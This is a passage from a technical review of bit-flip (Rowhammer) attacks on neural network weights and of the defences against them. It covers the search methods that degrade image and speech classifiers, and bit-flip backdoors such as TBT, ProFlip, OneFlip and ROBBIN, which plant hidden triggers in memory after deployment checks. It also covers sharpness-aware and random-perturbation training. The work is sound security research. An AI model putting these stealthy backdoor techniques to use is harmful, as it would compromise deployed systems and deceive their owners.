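The attack ran on real machines against 12 network architectures, covering image and speech recognition. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced each network to guessing, and the flipping took minutes. The attack had to flip only the bits on the list. Extra flips reduced the damage, probably because the search had chosen each flip to work with the ones before it.

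DeepHammer assumes an attacker who knows the weights, runs a program on the same machine and can read the file that holds the network. It also needs enough memory cells that can be flipped. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory with one flippable bit per hundred million, and neither progressive bit search nor DeepHammer reduced any of their six convolutional networks to guessing. Their attack, which accepts a flip anywhere in the small high-precision blocks, succeeded in up to 84% of runs. But few computers have memory with so few flippable bits. An earlier survey of 40 modules of DDR4, a common type, found a median of 33 per million, 3,300 times as many as in the simulation.

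### Training against the search

Rakin, He and Fan also tried a defence borrowed from work on malicious inputs. They trained a network on two losses at once, one for the intact weights and one for the same weights with a harmful bit flipped. This didn't make the network more robust. They argue that the network has so many bits, about 93 million, that some harmful ones will always remain however many the training has covered.

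The search tends to flip the leading bit of a weight near zero, which turns one of the smallest weights in a layer into one of the largest. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes two defences that train networks to have few or no weights near zero.

Binarisation-aware training restricts each weight to two values, +s and −s, so one bit can store it. Flipping that bit reverses the weight's sign but doesn't make it larger than any other weight in the layer. During training, the computer keeps a precise copy of every weight so that it can make small adjustments, but it calculates the loss with the two-valued versions. The network therefore learns to work with them.

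Piecewise clustering is a milder version that keeps 8-bit weights. For each layer, it adds a penalty to the loss, scaled by a coefficient, that grows with the squared distance of the positive weights from their average and of the negative weights from theirs. According to *ZeBRA* (2021), this changes the weights from a bell-shaped distribution around zero to one with two peaks. If the peaks lie near 60 and −60 in stored integers, flipping the leading bit of a 60 gives −68, which is little more than a change of sign. The weight still moves by 128, but its neighbours are now around 60 in magnitude instead of, say, 20, and can better outweigh the error.

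Zhezhi He and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to ruin a defended ResNet-20 as an undefended one, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11.

The second of these figures depends heavily on the baseline. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) point out that He and colleagues gave two averages for the same undefended VGG-11, 56.6 flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. Hector and colleagues reran the original code and got results close to 56. If the 480-fold gain was measured against 16.4, the defended network needed about 7,900 flips, and the gain over 56.6 would be smaller but still large, at about 139-fold.

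An attack on the VGG-11 that He and colleagues released needs only 10 flips, which Hector and colleagues traced to one outlier weight in each layer. That weight has a magnitude close to 3, while nearly all the others are close to zero. It stretches the scale for the whole layer, so flipping the leading bit of any weight adds an error of about 3. Hector and colleagues' own five VGG-11 networks had no such outliers.

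The number of flips needed also varies widely by chance between training runs. Hector and colleagues trained five undefended ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and attacked each one five times. The average number of flips needed ranged from 7.0 to 27.4 across the networks. If a defence doubles the count on a single network, the increase may therefore be due to chance.

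Binary networks are more resistant to bit flips but have lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy when nobody is attacking. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, tried to recover some of that accuracy. They made the numbers passed between layers binary as well, which increased resistance further, and then widened the layers during training to make up for the lost precision. On ImageNet, 5,000 flips reduced the accuracy of a fully binary network without the widening from 51.9% to 4.3%, and that of the widened network from 60.9% to 37.1%.

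### Changing the output code

A subtler attacker makes a network misclassify a few chosen inputs but classify the rest as before, so that the owner sees nothing wrong. This is easy in ordinary classifiers because each class has its own output, with its own weights in the last layer. An attacker can therefore raise the score for "cat" without changing the scores for "ship" or "truck".

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, removed this independence. They gave each class a code of 16 or more values, each 1 or −1, and trained the network to output the code of the right class. Any two codes agree in exactly half their positions. The network's answer is the class whose code best matches the output. Weights that feed one position of the code now affect the score of every class, so an attacker who changes them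 to make the network label dogs as cats also disturbs its answers for other images.

They tested the defence against two stealthy attacks. One, from *T-BFA* (2020), adapts progressive bit search to make the network classify all images of one class as another. The table gives their results for each 8-bit network with the longest code they tried on it.

| Network and data | Defence | Clean accuracy | Average flips | Accuracy on other classes after attack |
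|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | None | 92.3% | 27.9 | 84.4% |
| | Piecewise clustering | 91.1% | 74.9 | 76.8% |
| | Output codes | 90.3% | 281.8 | 46.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR100 | None | 78.4% | 10.1 | 74.3% |
| | Piecewise clustering | 76.1% | 88.4 | 64.0% |
| | Output codes | 71.7% | 143.6 | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 75.9% | 7.7 | 68.6% |
| | Piecewise clustering, weak | 74.6% | 26.2 | 57.6% |
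| | Piecewise clustering, strong | 68.7% | 48.7 | 54.8% |
| | Output codes | 73.3% | 145.1 | 50.6% |

Piecewise clustering lowered clean accuracy only slightly on the small network, but by over seven percentage points on ImageNet at the stronger setting. On ImageNet, output codes did better than the stronger setting on every measure in the table, and worse than the weaker one only in clean accuracy. Output codes made the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but it still moved between 92% and 99.6% of the chosen class. The ImageNet average of 145.1 flips has a standard deviation of 366, so a few very long attacks must have raised the average, and most attacks needed fewer flips.

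The second attack, introduced in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), changes the network's answer for a single image by flipping bits in the last layer. With the longest codes, the average number of flips against the small CIFAR10 network rose from 5.4 to 73.7, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 72.4%.

Özdenizci and Legenstein gave their attackers full knowledge of the codes and the training loss, which makes this a fairer test than most. The single-image attack needs one output per class, so they had to rewrite its objective. They could not get it to work on the larger networks and reported no result for them. Such a failure is weak evidence for a defence, since somebody else might make the attack work.

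### Attacking the defences again

Other researchers soon attacked binarisation and piecewise clustering with different objectives, and the two defences gave less protection. *T-BFA* reports success rates above 97% against both. Piecewise clustering made the attacker flip about twice as many bits and binarisation about five times as many, compared with 19-fold and 480-fold increases in the original tests. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), a follow-up to the 2021 paper, reports that the single-image attack still succeeded every time against piecewise clustering, although it needed more flips.

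These attacks have narrower goals than ruining the whole network, which may explain part of the difference. But *T-BFA* also used its method to ruin a whole network, by pushing every input into one class. This reduced accuracy to 10% with one-seventh of the flips that progressive bit search needed. *ZeBRA*, an attack that generates its own sample data from the network, also outperformed progressive bit search on ResNet-20 networks trained with piecewise clustering.

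*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that needs no search. It flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the early layers. In convolutional networks, it flips the sign of at most one weight in each kernel (a small grid of weights that detects a pattern such as an edge), because a second flip can partly cancel the first. Two flips removed 99.8% of a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The network had 32-bit weights, but the damage did not come from a flipped exponent bit making a weight huge, since a sign flip leaves the weight's magnitude unchanged.

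The paper also lists binarisation among the defences that its method bypasses. This seems to conflict with results in which other binary networks survived thousands of flips. One possible reason is that many binary networks keep their first and last layers at higher precision, which would leave an attacker some large weights to target. Galil and colleagues propose protecting the small share of sign bits that their method ranks as most dangerous.

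An attacker who knows a defence can sometimes turn it into a weakness. One early-exit design, SDN, adds small classifiers to the hidden layers so that many inputs get their answer before they reach the last layer, where some attacks place their flips. *Aegis* (2023) reports that when the attacker also flipped bits in all these classifiers, the attack in many cases succeeded more often than against an undefended network. The paper's design, also called Aegis, spreads its exits evenly, so an attacker has to corrupt more of them. In its designers' own tests, it withstood the adapted attacks better.

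The 2026 attack on high-precision blocks avoids the weights that these training methods protect. Piecewise clustering reshapes the 8-bit weights but not the biases. In an undefended 8-bit ResNet-18, Abumandour and colleagues found that one random flip in a high-precision block lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in an 8-bit block had a median effect of zero. They also tested two defences that do not rely on this kind of training. Limiting each layer's outputs, which had protected 32-bit networks well, did not change the attack's success rate because 8-bit arithmetic already imposes nearly the same limits. The other defence, a second network that checks the first one's answers, flagged over 96% of inputs after the attack but could not recover the right answers.

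### Why a flip count is not a lower bound

Progressive bit search ruins ResNet-18 with 13 flips, but 12 might also be enough. The search tries almost none of the roughly 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 12 bits out of 93.5 million.

The search also chooses one flip at a time. Suppose flip A raises the loss by 1 on its own, while flips B and C raise it by 0.1 each but by 10 together. The search takes A first and may never try B with C. It can also misrank flips that change a weight by a large amount, because it estimates their effect from the gradient at the starting point.

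Hector and colleagues tested progressive bit search on a digit classifier with one convolutional layer followed by four fully connected layers. The steepest gradients were in the last layer, so the search made nearly all its flips there. When they restricted the same search to the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%, so the original count had greatly overstated the network's robustness. On a similar network without the convolutional layer, the restricted search did worse than the unrestricted one, so an evaluator has to try both.

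Galil and colleagues saw an even larger effect in ShuffleNetV2, another compact classifier. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13% of its accuracy, while doing the same to the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9%.

When a defence raises the number of flips an attack needs, the network may have become harder to damage, or the training may have hidden the dangerous bits from one particular search. Only testing with stronger attacks can distinguish these explanations. The 2-fold and 5-fold gains against later attacks suggest that a good deal of the improvement first reported came from hiding the bits.

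The choice of target accuracy also inflates the flip counts. Hector and colleagues' VGG-11 networks needed between 43 and 113 flips on average to fall to 11% accuracy, but only 13 to 20 to fall to 25%, which is already too low to be useful for sorting pictures into ten classes. Most of the flips came after that point, and the number needed in this later stage also varied most from run to run. Hector and colleagues recommend giving the attacker a fixed number of flips, or at least reporting results for several accuracy levels.

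*DeepNcode* offers a limited guarantee of protection by storing each weight as a longer code word. Valid code words differ from one another in several bits, so changing one into another takes several flips no matter how the attacker chose the weight. The number of flips an attack needs is expected to rise about 6-fold for 4-bit weights and 11-fold for 8-bit weights. In one test on a 4-bit VGG-11, the average rose from 11.0 to 84.5. The code determines the expected multiplier, but the number of flips needed without the code still comes from a search.

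A true lower bound needs a proof that no set of flips up to a given size can succeed. Zhang and colleagues pursue this through formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted flip changes the network's answer. Such a proof would hold against any search method, but only for the flips and inputs it covers.

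## Planting a backdoor by flipping bits

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The network assigns any input with the trigger to a class the attacker picked in advance, and classifies all other inputs as usual. Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class, and clean accuracy here means its accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

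Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data. The owner can search the data for these examples or examine the trained network before deploying it. An attacker who flips bits plants the backdoor after those checks, in the copy of the weights held in memory. The file on disk is unchanged, so reloading it removes both the backdoor and the evidence.

### From hundreds of flips to a dozen

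*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) described the first attack of this kind, Targeted Bit Trojan. It changes weights in the last layer, which computes a score for each class from the outputs of the units before it. The attack uses the gradient to find the units with the most influence on the target class, then optimises a patch of pixels, the trigger, to make those units produce large outputs. Next, it adjusts the weights between these units and the target class to minimise the sum of the ordinary loss on clean images and the loss on triggered images labelled as the target class. The attacker then flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

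The main test used an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR10 and a trigger patch covering about a tenth of the image. Flipping 84 of the 88 million bits gave an attack success rate of 92% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.3%. Flipping 413 bits raised the success rate only to 93.2% but brought clean accuracy back up to 89.1%, so the extra flips mainly helped hide the backdoor.

*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) needed far fewer flips. Its search can pick a layer other than the last, and it changes one weight at a time, looking for the value that best serves both aims. On CIFAR10, 12 flips in a ResNet-18 gave 97.9% success and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 90.3%. On ImageNet, 15 flips gave 94.3% success and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

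Much of this success came from the strong trigger, which was already an attack on the unmodified network. Before any bit flips, the ProFlip patch alone caused ResNet-18 to assign 51% of CIFAR10 images to the target class and VGG-16 to assign 85%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that stores the most vulnerable table of weights as factors, which the computer multiplies together when it needs them. Against ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the attack's success rate fell to 73.7%, even though the attacker now made 111 flips. Against VGG-16, the attack still had a 90.4% success rate with 128 flips. In both tests the attacker switched to weights still stored in raw form, so the results don't cover an adaptive attacker who flips bits in the factors. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) tested its attack against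 piecewise clustering, the training penalty that keeps weights away from zero. The attack needed 43 flips to reach a higher success rate against that defence.

### One flip in a 32-bit network

Earlier attacks mostly chose the trigger first and then searched for flips to go with it. OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, first picks a single flip that the network can tolerate and then designs a trigger to exploit it.

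OneFlip flips a lower exponent bit in a positive 32-bit weight of the final layer, which raises the weight to between 1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit would wreck the network and make the attack obvious. In Li and colleagues' example, the weight goes from 0.75 to 1.5. The unit feeding this weight normally outputs 0.1, so the weight adds 0.15 to the target class's score, up from 0.075. They then optimise a faint pattern, spread over the image, that raises the unit's output to 10, so the weight adds 15. The unit's large output also reaches the other classes, but through smaller weights, so the target class gets the highest score.

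Flipping one bit plants a backdoor in the example network that Li and colleagues released. The flip raises a weight from about 0.107 to 1.707. Accuracy on clean images drops from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the network assigns every test image with the trigger to the target class.

Suitable weights are common. In the final layer of the CIFAR10 network, 789 of the 5,120 weights were suitable, with at least 69 for each class. The attack keeps a weight and its trigger only if, on a sample of 1,024 clean images, the flip lowers accuracy by no more than 0.1 points and the trigger works every time. The averages below are for weights that passed this test. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks in the other rows.

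| Data and network | Clean accuracy before | Points lost | Success, trigger and flip | Success, trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

Averaged over the four, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points. On CIFAR10 the loss is one test image in 10,000, which no owner would notice. Unlike ProFlip's patch, these triggers have little effect on their own. When Li and colleagues adapted Targeted Bit Trojan to 32-bit weights, it needed over 2,000 flips. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* has since described SOLEFLIP, a one-flip backdoor for quantised networks.

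Li and colleagues tested retraining as a defence. They trained each network for five more passes through its data, which changes the weights, and let the attacker respond by trying neighbouring bits in the same weight. The average success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR10 and to about 5% or less on the other three datasets. But on every dataset, at least one combination of weight and trigger still worked about 99% of the time. They conclude that the threat survives retraining. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attacker who cannot see the new weights doesn't know which combination works and would have to find it by trial on the running network.

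The OneFlip paper discusses two other defences without testing them. Tools that look for backdoors usually examine a network before deployment, and OneFlip changes the network only afterwards. Checking the weights at intervals leaves time for an attack between checks, though the next check should still find the flip. The paper suggests that an attacker could get past filters that reject suspicious inputs by borrowing stealthier triggers from other work.

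### Flips that nobody chose

All of these attacks start from a list of bits to flip. On a real memory chip, the attacker may be unable to flip those bits and may also flip others unintentionally.

Memory holds the weights in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, cite a measurement that about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, or about 16 per page. If half of them flip in each direction, a page has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of allowing one particular flip. An attacker with 262,000 pages, the number Roy and colleagues surveyed on each module, could expect about 65 that allow it. For two particular flips in the same page, the chance is about 1 in 16 million, so probably no page allows both. ProFlip's 12 flips on CIFAR10 were five bits in one 8-bit weight and seven in another, so by this estimate making them all is practically impossible.

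*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) dealt with the first problem by allowing only one chosen flip per page. OneFlip allows only one in the whole network. Neither attack controls whether other vulnerable cells in the page also flip. When Roy and colleagues ran the 2021 attack against an 8-bit VGG-16 on a Micron module, it hammered 112 pages and should have flipped 112 bits, but they counted 3,409 flips.

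They repeated both attacks on three DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, using CIFAR10 networks. The damage from unwanted flips depended on the number format. In the 8-bit VGG-16, clean accuracy stayed at about 92%, consistent with the earlier results on random flips, but the 2021 attack succeeded only 63% of the time. In the 32-bit VGG-16, OneFlip succeeded between 70% and 86% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, a drop that an owner would notice. OneFlip did well against the smaller ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest vulnerable cells, and much worse on the other two.

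The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues used the same square patch as the trigger for every method, but OneFlip was designed for a faint pattern over the whole image. They also used the same hammering for every method, and an attacker who wants only one flip might need less. The patch can't explain the loss of accuracy on clean images, however, because those images don't contain it. Li and colleagues flipped bits on real DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but their released code reproduces the published accuracy figures in software by changing exactly one bit, so those figures are best read as OneFlip's results when no other bits flip.

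In ROBBIN, an attack proposed by Roy and colleagues, the attacker first maps which bits flip on the target memory module. The attacker then searches for an arrangement of the weights in memory in which all the resulting flips together produce the backdoor and keep clean accuracy above a set floor, testing each arrangement on a private copy of the network with every mapped flip applied. The success rate was close to 90% or higher on all three modules, for both networks and both number formats, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the success rate was 97.7% and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

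ROBBIN's attacks on 8-bit CIFAR10 models used between 70 and 434 flips, which reverses the trend towards fewer flips, but they are more reliable on real memory. This undermines flip count as a measure of difficulty, because 12 flips that no chip can produce are harder to carry out than 400 that a given chip produces every time.

ROBBIN lowered the 8-bit ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. This drop is far larger than the one reported for OneFlip, and an owner could detect it by running test images through the live network. Much of ROBBIN's success also comes from the trigger alone, which sent 62% of images to the target class in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the 32-bit one without any flips.

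A defender can also use the map of vulnerable cells. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights out of every vulnerable page, clean accuracy recovered and the attack's success rate fell to what the trigger achieves without bit flips. This defense makes the vulnerable pages unavailable for weights, and they made up 7.1% of pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung. None of these tests involved GPU memory, and all of the attacks assume that the attacker has a full copy of the weights, which Wang, Tang and colleagues consider unrealistic in *Tossing in the Dark*.

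### Why ordinary loss does not reveal a backdoor

Flat-basin training reduces the rise in loss when the weights change, but no published study seems to have measured whether it also makes a network resist backdoors. The closest work, by Pranto and colleagues, measures how much ordinary accuracy a network loses to bit flips. Without direct evidence, we can only reason about the question, and there seems to be little reason to expect that flat-basin training protects against backdoors.

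Let w be the weights, d the change that the flips make and L the ordinary loss. Targeted Bit Trojan looks for a d that minimises

L(w + d) + T(w + d)

where T is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's class as the right answer. ProFlip's objective contains both terms as well. The attacker wants the first term low, and so does flat-basin training. If a flatter basin leaves more changes that do no harm to ordinary answers, the attacker has more to choose from.

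In OneFlip, the trigger raises the limit on the loss's curvature along the final-layer weight. With the standard loss for classifiers, this curvature is p(1 − p)h², where p is the probability that the network gives the class and h is the output of the unit feeding the weight. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the curvature is at most 0.0025 when the output is 0.1. With the trigger, the output is 10 and the limit is 25, which is ten thousand times as high. Sharpness-aware minimisation doesn't train on inputs with the trigger. As Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, it perturbs the weights but keeps the original training samples, and on those samples the loss already looks flat along this weight.

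An attacker may not have to leave the basin either. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) limited how far any weight could move and optimised both for matching the original network's predictions and for the backdoor. They succeeded on several image and language tasks with very small average changes to the weights, which shows that a backdoored network can lie very close to a clean one. Their attack adjusts weights freely within that limit rather than flipping bits, so it gives little indication of how many flips a backdoor would need.

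Flat training might weaken a network's response to a backdoor trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation also makes networks more robust to small malicious changes in the input, raising accuracy under such an attack from 3.4% to 25.4% in one comparison, and a trigger is also a change in the input. A weaker response would matter most against attacks like ProFlip and ROBBIN, whose triggers have a large effect even without the flipped bits. But those triggers are patches covering about a tenth of the image, a much cruder change than the ones in that test.

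*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) uses flatness to remove backdoors planted during training, and *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) uses it to make them harder to remove. Neither paper shows whether flatness affects backdoors planted by flipping bits. A direct test would be to train pairs of networks, one with a flat-basin method and one without, rerun the whole attack on each, including trigger design, and compare success rates for the same number of flips.

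## Sharpness-aware training tested against weight noise

Several groups have measured how well flat-basin training preserves a network's ordinary accuracy when its weights change. They mostly changed the weights by adding small random errors, or noise, to all of them at once. The two main training methods calculate the gradient at a point near the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) picks a nearby point with high loss, while random weight perturbation (RWP) picks one at random.

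### One step of SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make networks more accurate on new data. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(w) at the current weights w. SAM minimises

max L(w + e), over all changes e no longer than r

which is the highest loss within a distance r. Finding the true maximum at every training step would take too long, so SAM makes a single guess. It calculates the gradient on a batch of training examples, moves the weights a distance r in the uphill direction and calculates the gradient again there. It then returns to the starting point and updates the weights with the second gradient.

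For example, the two-weight loss L = (100x² + y²)/2 has a curvature of 100 along x and 1 along y. At the point (0.1, 1), the gradient is (10, 1), with length about 10.05. With r = 0.05, SAM moves uphill by about (0.050, 0.005), to (0.150, 1.005), where the gradient is about (14.98, 1.005). The x component of the gradient has grown by half, while the y component has grown by only 0.5%. With a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient to give the update) of 0.005, one step of ordinary training would reduce x from 0.1 to 0.05, and one step of SAM would reduce it to about 0.025.

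On a loss like this one, SAM multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature c by 1 + rc/|g|, where |g| is the length of the first gradient. The factor grows as the weights approach the valley floor and |g| shrinks. At (0.01, 0) the ordinary gradient is 1 and SAM's is 6, so a step at the same learning rate moves x past the floor to −0.02. SAM keeps overshooting and cannot settle in a steep valley, which helps explain why it tends to end up in a wider basin when a network has many.

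SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the training time. Foret and colleagues therefore let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes through the data to make the comparison fair. SAM still reduced the error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

A single uphill step can badly underestimate the worst-case rise in loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with a 100-step search, which found a rise up to ten times as large in one network. They also found that SAM improved accuracy substantially only when it chose the uphill direction on small batches, such as 128 images. Choosing it on the whole training set, which is closer to the stated objective, helped little. Flatter networks were not always more accurate. On CIFAR-100, SAM with batches of 1,024 images reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its error was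 higher, at 28.3% compared with 25.1%. SAM's success on new data is therefore weak evidence that its networks tolerate damage to their weights.

### Harmful and random perturbations

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) published a method almost identical to SAM, six months before SAM and for a different purpose. They wanted networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, alters each training image to raise the loss and then trains the network on the altered images. But it works much better on the training images than on new ones. In one network, accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images was 84% for the training set and 43% for the test set.

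Adversarial weight perturbation extends adversarial training to the weights. After altering the images to raise the loss, it shifts the weights to raise the loss further, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In one comparison, this raised the best accuracy on altered test images from 52.8% to 55.4%. Training took only about 8% longer, because adversarial training already calculates ten gradients per step to alter the images.

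Wu and colleagues tested their networks on altered inputs, not damaged weights, and tolerance of one does not imply tolerance of the other. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to reduced overfitting. Large weight perturbations during training made networks worse at handling altered inputs, perhaps by using up capacity needed for that task.

RWP is simpler. At each step it adds fresh random noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. It needs only one gradient per step, so training takes about as long as usual.

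In the two-weight example, RWP would have no effect on average. The gradient there is proportional to the weights, so the effects of noise in opposite directions cancel out. Noise with standard deviation s raises the average loss by 101s²/2 everywhere in the valley, so it doesn't steer the weights toward any particular part of it. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and RWP steers the weights toward places where the average curvature is lower.

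Random noise also has to be much larger than a chosen perturbation to raise the loss by the same amount. On a trained ResNet-18, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, needed noise about a hundred times as long as SAM's perturbation. Such large noise can keep training from converging, so they combine the gradient at the noisy weights with the gradient at the clean ones. Two processors can calculate these gradients at the same time, which is impossible with SAM because its second gradient depends on its first. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.2% for SAM and 76.8% for plain RWP, all measured with undamaged weights.

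Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length to test whether its direction matters. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.5% to 76.5%, about the same as with ordinary training. Larger random noise added to ordinary training nearly matched SAM at one setting, with 80.1% accuracy, but the network then fitted its training images less well (95.7% against nearly 100%).

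### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* shows that multiplying one layer's weights and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the measured sharpness but not the outputs. This rescaling objection applies to any fixed radius r, so sharpness alone cannot explain how well a network performs on new data.

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two weights that rescaling moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3). Suppose the output depends only on their product, which is 1 in both cases. A change of length 0.1 can raise the product to about 1.15 from (1, 1), but to about 1.30 from (3, 1/3), where most of the change goes into the small weight. The second version looks about twice as sensitive, although it computes the same function.

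Kwon and colleagues' method, a scale-adjusted form of SAM, divides the change in each weight by that weight's magnitude before measuring the total length, so large weights can move further than small ones. In the example, the most harmful change now multiplies both weights by about 1.07 from either starting point, and the product reaches 1.15. Kwon and colleagues proved that rescaling never affects this adjusted sharpness. It also correlated better with the gap between training and test loss, with a rank correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

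Another reply is that training rarely produces such lopsided networks. In an experiment in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network mid-training made its sharpness jump, but the sharpness quickly fell again with further training. This makes extreme cases less worrying, though smaller differences in scale could still distort a comparison between two training methods.

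Methods that add noise usually set its size relative to the weights. Wu and colleagues limit each layer's perturbation to a small fraction of the overall size of its weights, often 0.5%. Li, Tao and colleagues scale the noise separately for each filter, the group of weights that detects one pattern.

With damaged weights, how much rescaling matters depends on where the errors come from. If every weight can be wrong by up to 0.1 whatever its size, the version with weights of 3 and 1/3 is more fragile, and a fixed radius measures this correctly. But much hardware fits its range to the largest weight in a group, so the errors scale with the weights, and multiplying the whole group by ten gives no protection. Storage in 8-bit integers behaves similarly.

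### SAM and RWP on noisy weights

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) directly compares SAM and RWP on networks with damaged weights. The team, mostly from Sandia National Laboratories, was interested in analogue computing. An analogue chip can store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing currents through the cells. This saves energy, but the stored values are never exact.

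Their main tests used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. After training, they added normally distributed noise to every weight, scaled to the largest weight in its filter, so a noise level of 0.02 means a typical error of about 2% of that largest weight. They averaged each result over three trained networks and ten random draws of noise. The table gives the best accuracy for each method at each noise level, with the strength of the training perturbation held constant or gradually increased.

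| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| RWP, constant | 79.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, constant | 81.2% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| RWP, increasing | not given | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, increasing | not given | 79.5% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

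SAM does best under slight noise and RWP under heavy noise. At a noise level of 0.02, much of SAM's lead comes from its higher accuracy without noise. The noise lowered SAM's accuracy by about two percentage points, about as much as with ordinary training, and RWP's by just over one. At 0.07, the best constant RWP network was 14 points more accurate than the ordinary one, while the best constant SAM network was only 6.5 points more accurate.

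These differences are larger than the variation between runs, except at 0.03, where SAM's result varied by about a point between noise draws and by another point between trained networks. The ranking at 0.02 and 0.07 was the same for seven ResNets of different depths and widths. It also held for Laplace noise, which produces more large errors than normal noise does. RWP networks trained on normal noise did almost as well against Laplace noise as those trained on it, 68.0% against 68.3% at the highest level. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the hardware's errors to train for them.

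The figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because Jacobson and colleagues chose the point in training at which each network was most accurate on the noisy test images. An engineer would have to make that choice on separate data. The selection probably helps ordinary training and SAM most, because their tolerance of noise peaked partway through training and then declined, while RWP with large training noise kept improving until the end. RWP's lead at high noise is therefore unlikely to come from this selection.

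### Training with more noise than expected

Jacobson and colleagues found that a network handles noise better when it is trained with more noise than it will face in testing. Earlier work on analogue hardware had assumed that the two levels should match. At test noise of 0.07, training noise of 0.07 gave 59.4% accuracy and training noise of 0.08 gave 61.4%. At test noise of 0.05, the best training noise was 0.06. At test noise of 0.02, any training noise from 0.02 to 0.05 gave nearly the same result.

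Their explanation starts from a limit on the expected loss on new data. With high probability, if the training noise is larger than the test noise and both are small,

loss on new data with test noise ≤ loss on training data with training noise + h(|w|²/s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the training noise, |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and h is a function that increases with its argument. More training noise makes the training data harder to fit, which raises the first term on the right. But it lowers the second term, which allows for the difference between the training data and new data. If the second term falls by more than the first rises, extra noise gives a better guarantee.

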